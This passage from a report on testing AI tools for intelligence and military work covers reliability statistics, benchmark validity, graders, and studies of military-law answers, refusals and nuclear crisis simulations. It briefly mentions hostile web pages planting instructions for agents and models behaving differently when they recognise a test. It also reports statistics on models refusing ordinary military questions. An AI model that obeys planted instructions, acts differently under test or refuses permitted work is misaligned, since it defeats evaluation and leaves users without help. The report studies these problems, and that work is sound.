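The order matters because a team that starts with measures will tend to choose the ones it already has. For generative AI, the cross-government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* suggests combining human review with automatic scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words that a text shares with a reference version. If a summary credits a rumour to "the port authority" when it came from "an anonymous channel", the ROUGE score hardly changes because only a few words differ,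 but the error could badly mislead an analyst.

### A worked example: summarising open-source reports

For example, a team of analysts might watch a foreign coastline for signs of military activity. Every morning they receive about 20 public reports from newspapers, trade websites and social media. They want a tool whose task is to condense these reports into one page. The analysts will use the page to help decide which reports to read in full and whether to request satellite images, which are scarce.

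The operating limits might allow public reports in English and Russian, up to ten pages long and no more than a week old. They might also restrict the tool to trained analysts on the team and prohibit anyone from forwarding a summary as finished intelligence.

Three failures matter most in the text. An *omission* leaves out a fact from the reports that the reader needs for the decision. An *invented claim* is a statement that none of the reports supports, even if it is true. A *wrong attribution* credits a statement to a person or source that did not make it. At the other layers, the product might fail to load a report, an analyst might stop opening the original reports, or a colleague might paste a summary into a briefing for ministers.

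The team then ranks these failures by severity. For this decision, an error is severe if it could change the analysts' view of whether military forces are moving, and minor otherwise. Omitting a sentence about diverted tankers would be minor for analysts looking for warships, but it could be severe for a team that estimates fuel supplies. The team should write down its ranking before it sees any outputs, so that a preference for one product does not influence it.

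It also helps to consider how likely an analyst is to catch each error. An analyst who looks for the source of an invented claim won't find one. An omission leaves nothing in the output to check, so the analyst would have to read the original reports to find it, which is the work the tool is meant to save.

Here is one item from a small test set. The reports, outputs and scores are all invented.

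- A local newspaper reports that a port will close two of its four fuel berths for repairs from 10 March.
- An anonymous social media channel says that a naval supply ship will arrive this week.
- A shipping website reports that three tankers have diverted to another port, and that the harbour master denies any plan for a naval visit.

The four facts in the answer key are the berth closures, the rumour about the ship, the diverted tankers and the denial. A summary earns a point for each fact it states correctly without crediting it to the wrong source, and loses a point for each invented claim.

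System A writes: "Two of the port's four fuel berths will close for repairs from 10 March. An anonymous channel says a naval supply ship will arrive this week, which the harbour master denies." It leaves out the tankers, so it scores three.

System B writes: "Two of the port's four fuel berths will close for repairs from 10 March, and three tankers have diverted. The port authority says a naval supply ship will arrive this week, which the harbour master denies." It also scores three, but it presents an anonymous rumour as an official statement. The analysts might request satellite images because of this error.

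The full test set has five such bundles of reports, each worth four points:

| Bundle | System A's error | Points | System B's error | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | Omits the diverted tankers (minor) | 3 | Credits the rumour to the port authority (severe) | 3 |
| Airfield | Omits a building contractor's name (minor) | 3 | Adds a second squadron that no report mentions (severe) | 3 |
| Power station | None | 4 | Omits that soldiers have taken over the control room (severe) | 3 |
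| Border crossing | Omits the length of the queue (minor) | 3 | Omits the length of the queue (minor) | 3 |
| Rail depot | Omits the start time of a strike (minor) | 3 | None | 4 |
| Total | No severe errors | 16 | Three severe errors | 16 |

Both systems score 16 out of 20, or 80%, but only System B makes errors that could mislead the team about military activity. The team could count each severe error as five minor ones. System A would then have 4 penalty points and System B 16, but a system with 16 trivial omissions would get the same score as System B. It is clearer to report severe errors separately and set a limit for them. Either way, five bundles are far too few to show that System A is safer.

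Existing measures cover only part of this. Janjeva and colleagues list one, FActScore, which tests whether reliable sources support a text's claims. It can catch invented claims, but a summary that contained only the berth closures would still score well, so testers need an answer key to find omissions.

### Comparing the tool with current practice

To measure how well analysts do without the tool, the team could ask them to summarise the same bundles by hand in their usual time, then have assessors score all the summaries without knowing who or what wrote them. If the analysts make a severe error in 2% of bundles and the tool makes one in 10%, the time saved may not justify the extra severe errors.

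The Home Office pilot included a comparison of this kind. *Asylum*, a minister's written answer (Norris, 2026), reports that officials with AI summaries reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. This implies that the comparison group took about 72 minutes. The Home Office also reviewed case outcomes and found no apparent effect on the quality of decisions.

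However, technical specialists had checked every summary before the officials saw it, and had removed the 9% that they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how officials would have handled those summaries. In routine use, somebody would have to check the summaries, which would take up some of the time saved. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (Open Rights Group, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know whether the errors were concentrated in certain nationalities, languages or complex cases. The coastline team would face the same question about Russian reports, and should score them separately from English ones.

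For the person layer, the team could time how long analysts take to find the passage behind a claim, and test whether they notice errors. For the organisation layer, it could follow a sample of summaries for a month to see who received them and whether anyone removed the warnings. A legal adviser would check what personal information the tool stores.

### When the summariser becomes an agent

Suppose the supplier now offers a version that finds the reports itself. Janjeva and colleagues tried a program like this, llm_osint, for their case study. It builds a dossier on a named person. An agent first searches the web for basic details such as age, education and employment, then uses the results to write more specific questions and searches again.

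The agent recovered well from some problems. When a search for a man's pets returned his age, it recognised the mistake and tried different words. But it reported that an actor had between 2.6 million and 8.4 million Instagram followers, without working out that the lower figure was several years old. The researchers thought that a human analyst would have checked the dates. Nothing in the answer was invented, so it would have passed a test for unsupported claims alone.

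The coastline team would have to rewrite each test item as a question, such as "What has changed at the port since Monday?", because the agent chooses its own sources. The team could save a copy of several thousand web pages so that every product searches the same material, then run a smaller test on the live web. An omission could now mean either that the agent never found the report or that it found the report and left out the fact. Testers need a log of every search and page to tell which happened. They should also add outdated information and confusion between people with the same name to the list of failures.

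Another experiment by Janjeva and colleagues showed how errors can build up across steps. Two simulated characters discussed breakfast. In one character's record of the conversation, they had decided on pancakes, while in the other's they had eaten them. Later steps relied on both versions, so the simulation became inconsistent. An AI agent used for intelligence work could similarly record a planned troop movement as completed. Testers should therefore check the agent's intermediate notes as well as its final answer.

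The operating limits also have to cover the agent's actions. The suggested uses of llm_osint included writing a psychological report on the person and listing ways to get into their internet accounts. A team that wants port news should block such requests and test that the block works. If the agent can send alerts or register on websites, the team should rank failures partly by whether anyone can undo them. Janjeva and colleagues recommended keeping a human in the loop, recording every action and documenting the worst that the agent could do. Two useful measures from the cross-government framework are how long staff take to shut the system down completely and how often they override its decisions. The team also needs separate security tests because a hostile website could plant instructions for the agent.

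The comparison changes too. The agent's rival is now an analyst with a search engine and the same amount of time.

### The cost of testing every use

A large agency might have 50 uses for AI and three possible suppliers for each, which makes 150 combinations to test. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2025 that case-by-case evaluation rarely scales. Even general benchmarks can be expensive. They noted that running HELM, a large set of tests from Stanford University, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Tests with trained analysts also take them away from their normal work.

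Testing can be more thorough where the risk is higher, as the cross-government framework recommends. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work take another one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming or studies with human participants can take several more. Concerning or surprising results in one tier lead to testing in the next.

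That trigger suits a search for dangerous capabilities, but it is risky for fitness testing. A summarising tool could pass every automated test and still fail because analysts stop checking its output. The minimum depth of testing should therefore depend on the consequences of an error, whatever the early results. The AI Security Institute itself considers it an open question how far light tests can replace deeper ones, and advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

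Teams can also reuse evidence about the model. If one agency has shown that a model often misreads Russian place names, another can rule out that model for Russian reports or require a separate translation step. Good results are harder to carry over. Vishwarupe and colleagues tried four set-ups with three leading models and had coders rate 180 transcripts without knowing which set-up had produced them. An instruction to help users verify answers raised one model to the top score on that measure but made no difference to another. An agency that changes the model inside a product should therefore repeat the system tests, even if everything else stays the same.

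NIST wants to combine general and specific testing. NIST official Przybocki told GovCIO Media that both are important, and later versions of NIST's programme will let agencies adjust scores to the risk they can tolerate (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

The objection is persuasive for low-risk uses, for which a short automated test and a brief trial may be enough. It is weaker for high-stakes uses. Skilled analysts need a long time to write the reports and answer keys, but they only have to write them once. The team can reuse them for every competing product and after each update, as long as it keeps them away from suppliers.

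## How much testing supports a claim that a system is reliable?

An agency needs more test cases to rule out rarer failures. Passing 300 independent cases without a failure supports a claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time. A claim of less than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases. Both figures hold only if the test resembles the real work, the model has not seen the questions before, and the scoring is right. Adding cases does not help if any of these conditions is not met.

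### Putting a range around a score

Suppose a tool summarizes 100 reports in a test, and 90 of the summaries are acceptable. The 100 reports are a sample of all the reports the tool will process, and a different 100 would probably give a slightly different score. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh reports and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true success rate.

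For a success rate p in n independent trials, the usual approximation of the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 90 passes in 100 trials, the interval runs from about 84% to 96%, though more exact methods move it down by a point or so. With 900 passes in 1,000, it narrows to between 88% and 92%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trials.

Comparing two systems is harder still. In the coastline example, System B made three severe errors in five bundles of reports and System A made none. But if three errors fell at random among the ten summaries, all three would land on the same system one time in six. If analysts make severe errors in 2% of bundles and a tool makes them in 10%, the team would need to test each on about 140 bundles to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the tool's true rate were 4%, the team would need about 1,100 bundles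 for each.

Statisticians call this calculation a power analysis. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends it for choosing the number of test items. The network has ten members, including Britain and the United States. *Best Practice* also calls for reporting results with confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty. But *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Government evaluators sometimes do report uncertainty. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a chart with 95% confidence intervals around each model's score.

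### When a test finds no failures

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. A single failure in the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

| Claim: the system fails less than | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
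|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 30 | 47 |
| 1 time in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The rule is rough for very small tests. By an exact calculation, System A's clean record on five bundles is compatible with severe errors in as many as 45% of bundles. The coastline team receives one bundle each morning, so collecting 300 would take more than a year of working days.

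Few teams can run 30,000 trials with expert scoring. They could concentrate on difficult cases, such as bad scans and contradictory sources, to expose weaknesses sooner. The failure rate on hand-picked cases is not the rate to expect in service, though, so the team should report it separately from the expected service rate. Teams could also use Bayesian statistics to combine new results with earlier evidence. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes Bayesian methods as more principled for small studies, although evalstats, the statistical tool it presents, does not use them. Bayesian methods would suit an agency with good records from a similar system, but a buyer who starts out optimistic about a product could use them to justify a weak test.

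### Test items that resemble one another

The rule of three applies to independent trials. Suppose a team writes ten questions about each of 30 reports, and the tool answers all 300 correctly. If a report is easy to read, all ten questions about it are probably easy to answer, so the team has learned less than it would have from asking one question about each of 300 reports.

A standard adjustment divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r. Here m is the number of questions per report and r measures how alike the results within a report are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (they all pass or fail together). If r is 0.5, the 300 questions count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to over 5%. If r is 1, the team has only 30 independent trials and a bound of 10%. The same problem arises if the team runs 60 bundles five times each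 and counts the runs as 300 independent trials.

The right calculation also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating test questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 guidance on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalised accuracy*, which is performance across all similar questions. In NIST's analysis of 22 leading models on three public benchmarks, the intervals for generalised accuracy were wider, and two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

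An agency will rarely see the reports in its test set again, so it almost always needs generalised accuracy. It should draw test reports from different months, places and sources. Even then, the result applies only to the kind of material in the archive. Results on reports from a quiet year may be a poor guide to how the tool will perform in a crisis.

### Errors across steps and runs

Small error rates add up when an agent works through a long task. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%, and a 90% chance requires about 99.5% per step.

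The steps in a real task are seldom independent. An agent may notice a failed search and try again, which makes the simple calculation too pessimistic, or it may carry an early mistake into every later step. Teams should therefore measure success on whole tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average can hide those few.

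Two systems with the same average success rate can also differ in consistency. Suppose Tool C and Tool D both succeed in 70% of runs. Tool C always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest, while Tool D has a 70% chance of success on every task. If a team runs each task five times, Tool C will succeed all five times on 70% of tasks and Tool D on only 17%, but Tool D will succeed at least once on more than 99% of tasks.

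Researchers call the share of tasks that a system completes in at least one of k attempts *pass@k*, and the share it completes in all k attempts *pass^k*. Misuse testers often care about pass@k, but an analyst who runs a tool once each morning needs a high pass^k. Tool C is also easier to manage, since the agency can identify the tasks it fails and set operating limits that exclude them.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using the 165 research tasks for a general assistant in GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. One of their measures gives each task a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36.

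Consistency was low for all the models. Accuracy rose quickly over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These results come from two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and do not cover models released since mid-2026. Still, they show that an agency cannot assume a more accurate model will be more consistent.

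How much this matters depends on who acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. It is useful as an assistant only if the person checking its work can spot the failures.

### Searching for rare events

A high accuracy score can be almost meaningless when an agency is looking for something rare. Suppose a counter-terrorism unit uses a model to screen one million messages, of which 100 contain real threats. The model detects 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages.

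| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

About one alert in 102 is a real threat. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the unit needs around 840 hours of work to find 99 threats. The model is 99% accurate, but a program that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate.

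The unit could easily miss this in testing. If its test set contained 100 threats and 100 harmless messages, the model would raise 99 true alerts and one false one, so 99% of its alerts would be correct. A test report should therefore give the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, along with the number of alerts to expect given the volume of messages and the proportion of threats in service.

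For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the rate is lower than that takes a test on 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. Harmless messages are plentiful, but real threats are scarce, and a model that catches 99 out of 100 in a test could have a true detection rate of about 95%.

### Whether the test measures what it claims to

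*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A tool might do well on multiple-choice questions about foreign news reports, which shows that it can answer a question it is given. The coastline team needs to know whether the tool can pick out what matters without being asked.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine how benchmarks define and test abilities. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused data that was easy to get. For example, a benchmark might reuse a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam's numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic, so a system that scores well may not do as well with harder numbers. The percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two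 of them examined the same paper. The review covered academic benchmarks up to 2024, so it provides no direct evidence about classified tests.

An agency can check validity by comparing scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give related scores, and those scores should be distinguishable from scores for other abilities. If a summarising test ranks products in the same order as a test of fluent writing but in a different order from a test of finding omissions, the summarising test is probably rewarding style. The agency can also check whether the products that score best make the fewest severe errors in a trial with analysts.

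### Leaked test questions

Test questions may have appeared in a model's training data. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of questions of a given kind, but 30% of the test questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. It will score 79%. A larger test with the same proportion of leaked questions would give a narrower confidence interval, but around 79% rather than 70%.

Keeping the questions private reduces this risk. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, 600 chemistry questions developed with the US evaluation body CAISI, which had recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale has an interest in this view because it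 sells testing services, but the reasoning is sound. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme will also grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026), starting with models that process both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

Secret documents are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but a team that sends test questions to a supplier's servers may expose those questions before the next test. The team can check for leaks by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the old and new questions. Models with internet access can also look up answers during the test.

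Testers can also cause a leak by adjusting the instructions until the system does well on the test questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, using 70–80% for adjusting the system, and reserving 20–30% for the final score. The AI Security Institute also uses separate tasks for adjustment and testing.

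These proportions are better suited to finding a model's best performance than to supporting a reliability claim. A team with 300 bundles would have 60 to 90 left for the final test. Even if the system made no severe errors on 60 bundles, the team could claim only that the severe error rate is below 5%. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more. A team buying a finished product has little to adjust, so it should keep most of its bundles for the final test.

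### Prompts, settings and graders

Small changes in wording can alter a test result. Rabanser and colleagues had a model rewrite each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning, as when one customer says "cancel my subscription" and another says "end my plan". Some models did noticeably worse with the new wording, although most coped well when the researchers made software tools fail. An agency should collect the phrasings its own analysts use and test the system with several of them.

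A model's settings and the tools around it also affect its score. Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering, and more reasoning usually improves results but costs more. Two companies may offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one limits the length of text it can process. The International Network recommends recording all of this, along with whether safeguards were on. Fitness testers should test with the settings the agency will pay for and use in service. Even then, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

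Many evaluators use another language model to score answers, because experts are slow and expensive. Suppose 2% of a tool's summaries contain a severe error, and an automated grader catches 80% of these but also flags 3% of the sound summaries. The measured error rate would be about 4.5%, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged summaries would be sound. If a better tool halved the true rate to 1%, the measured rate would fall only to 3.8%.

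Testers can correct for this if they know how often the grader errs. They subtract the false-flag rate from the reported rate, then divide by the detection rate minus the false-flag rate. Here that gives (4.5 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or about 2%. Experts have to score a sample themselves to find the grader's error rates. The AI Security Institute calibrates its automated graders against scores from human experts. The sample must include enough severe errors, because a grader that catches eight out of ten in the sample could have a true detection rate between about 44% and 97%.

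The answer key can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. With the faulty tasks included, some models looked overconfident because they had assigned high confidence to correct answers that the key marked as wrong.

### What a test report should state

Official guidance covers part of what a decision-maker needs. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST announced draft guidance on choosing, running and reporting automated tests. It is unclear whether NIST has published a final version. The International Network's document builds on the draft but does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results, and an agency with secret data and unusual tasks needs help with both.

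*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, recommended that reports include variation between runs, worst-case outcomes and sensitivity to wording. It draws on the same research as Rabanser and colleagues' paper, so it is not independent support for their findings, but an official deciding whether to approve a system would need all three. A useful report would state:

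- the claim, and the tasks, data and users that it covers
- the exact version of the model and product, with the instructions, tools and settings
- the number of test cases, where they came from and how many share a source
- the number of runs per case, and how often the results differed
- the number of severe errors, with a confidence interval and the worst example in full
- the effect of rewording the instructions
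- who or what scored the answers, and how often experts agreed
- how the team kept the final test separate from any adjustment and away from the supplier
- how well people do the same task without the system

For the coastline tool, "99% reliable" would tell an official very little. A better statement might read: "In 300 bundles from 300 different days, the tool made a severe error in three. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 0.2% to 2.9%. We ran 50 of the bundles five times, and in four of them a severe error appeared in some runs but not others." (The figures are invented.)

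Even a clear interval may not influence the decision. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* raises, but does not test, the possibility that users would ignore uncertainty even when given sound statistics. One remedy is to convert the interval into events the official can picture. If the team uses the tool on 250 mornings a year, this interval means between one seriously misleading page every two years and about seven a year.

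## How well do language models perform on military and intelligence tasks?

Several language models correctly answer about 95% of multiple-choice questions on military law and ethics. They do worse when they have to write their own plan, and in simulated crises a deadline or a change of language can reverse their advice. These findings come mostly from studies of combat and crisis decisions, so they are weaker evidence of how well models would do an analyst's daily work of summarising reports and judging sources.

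### Questions about military law

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions about the rules that US forces must follow. The researchers, from Virginia Tech, took the rules from the Defense Department's manual on the law of war, a Marine Corps course text on rules of engagement (the orders that define when troops may use force) and the department's ethics regulation. They gave the exact text of each rule to Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which drafted questions with three possible answers. People then checked that the source supported the correct answer and ruled out the other two. Several reviewers independently marked a subset of the questions, and the team dropped those the reviewers disagreed on.

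The answer key is probably sound, but the questions look easy. One describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The two wrong answers are that no military advantage can ever justify a civilian death and that the law gives such civilians no protection. Someone who had never read the manual could probably pick the correct answer, which is to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

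Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o had the highest score, 95.4%. Mistral 7B had the lowest of the 20 models listed, 81.1%. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 89.6%. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the order of the leading models means little. Models were better at spotting facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing duties. They did worse than usual on the treatment of detainees.

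The benchmark counts any reply that does not choose one of the three answers as a failure, including refusals. Refusals were rare, and the highest rate was 1.7%, or nine questions, for Qwen 3 Next 80B. But reviewers had screened the questions to avoid violent content, so models probably refuse ordinary military requests more often than they did on this test.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model was likely to refuse. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% of them, GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% and Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1%. DeepSeek R1 answered about two-thirds. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military language models and so has an interest in showing that general-purpose ones refuse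 too much. Their software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a judge model then classified the replies that contained one. An evasive reply without such a phrase would have counted as an answer, and the answer rate does not measure whether the answers were correct.

Among the models given both tests, GPT-5 Mini refused none of the questions on military law but 94.7% of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% and 25.8%, respectively. Neither test gives the refusal rate an agency should expect, because one team filtered out violent content and the other set out to find refusals. An agency could measure its own rate by running a random sample of its staff's requests from last month through the product.

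### Writing a plan

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice legal problems that nobody has pointed out, which is harder than choosing the lawful option from a list. Nine models were asked to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with country names replaced by labels such as "Nation A". The scenarios include military targets next to hospitals or cultural sites.

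Many different written plans can be acceptable, so three experts in military law wrote checklists instead of a fixed answer key. A checklist might include whether the plan compares the expected military advantage with the likely harm to civilians. Three language models then applied the checklists and decided by majority vote whether each plan was lawful.

| Model | Legal compliance | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
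| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The compliance figures cover only the scenarios that a model answered. If refusals counted as failures, as they do in ARMOR 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro's compliance would fall to about 72% and it would drop from second place to fifth. This estimate assumes that the refused scenarios contained a typical number of legal constraints. An agency choosing a planning tool should look at compliance both with and without refusals counted, because a refusal harms no civilians but still leaves an officer without help.

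Refusals also depended on the region. The three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. A team working on the Middle East could meet far more refusals than average. The pattern also suggests that the models may have recognised the conflicts even though the researchers had removed the names. That would weaken the test, because a model that recognises a battle might remember how it ended instead of working out what to do. The researchers discarded scenarios that models could recite, but their more sensitive check for memorised text worked only on the open models.

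The main weakness is the judging. The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, their verdicts matched those of human experts 85% to 93% of the time. That agreement is high enough to distinguish a score of 92% from one of 31%, but not to rank the top three models.

Models similar to those in ARMOR 2025 did noticeably worse here. A Llama 4 model scored 94.3% on ARMOR's multiple-choice questions, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 75.6% on written plans. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.8% on the questions, and the later V3.2 scored 82.2% on the plans. The gaps are only a rough guide because the scoring methods differ, but Li and colleagues offer a plausible reason for them. Models that broke the law had usually failed to notice that a legal constraint applied, which a multiple-choice question would have made clear.

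Instructing a model to set out its reasoning before deciding may help. When five of the models did this, their compliance rose by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Compressing a model lowered compliance. Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it fits on a small computer, which is useful for troops without a reliable connection. The heaviest compression in the study cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%. If an agency deploys a compressed model, tests of the full version can't be relied on to show how well it will comply.

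### Simulated crises

Research on escalation began with much weaker models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the models chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the training on human feedback that companies use to shape a model's behaviour.

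Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this experiment in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using one small model, Mistral 7B. Asking the model to write down ways of reducing risk before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. Their results show that the original findings depended partly on the set-up. But a model that has just listed ways to calm a crisis will naturally choose calmer actions, and the experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Even with the new instruction, escalation increased over the 14 days.

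In 2023, Kenneth Payne tested a model's assessment of the invasion of Ukraine. His more elaborate later study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

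In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning battlefield strikes with smaller nuclear weapons. This figure may slightly overstate actual use, because the scale ranks some nuclear threats above limited strikes. No model made a concession, although the menu offered eight kinds, from a minor one to full surrender. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting position.

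Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. In games with no fixed end, it was cautious and lost to both rivals. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time. Payne suggests that OpenAI's safety training gives the model a high threshold for escalation, which pressure can overcome, though nobody outside the company can confirm this. The deadlines also came with different stories, which may explain part of the effect.

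To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. This caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower but still extreme level of escalation. Reports that cite the number of nuclear wars should separate those the models chose from those caused by simulated accidents.

### Advice on foreign policy

Benchmarks of foreign-policy decisions test models on many short questions instead of a few long games. Researchers at Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*). They found large differences between models. With three options, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force 26 percentage points more often than the larger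 one. Answers also depended on which options were offered. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but usually chose a threat when that was also an option.

The same two organisations then studied nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 151 scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked everything five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and chose threats in between 8% and 22%.

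The models' answers were often inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that the next answer might be very different.

The country receiving the advice also affected the answers, but in different ways on the two benchmarks. In the 2025 study, models recommended force more readily to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. In the 2026 study, models chose nuclear options for the United States in about 10% of answers, the lowest rate of the nine nuclear-armed states, and for North Korea in 31%. The 2026 study used different models and asked about nuclear weapons, so neither result disproves the other. Some differences between countries may be reasonable. In a small follow-up test, a quarter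 of the written answers about China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

Neither benchmark has an answer key or a group of human experts for comparison. Both measure what a model tends to recommend, which is useful to know, but not whether the recommendation is wise.

### What a simulation can and cannot show

The language a model works in can also affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise the only nuclear-armed side in a game. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. In a further test, telling the model in English to reason in Japanese also sharply reduced launch recommendations. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

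GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Advise the only nuclear-armed side in a board game, with instructions to win | Recommended a launch in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power, with no deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power, with a deadline | Reached that level in every game |
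| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | Choose one of five responses to a written crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

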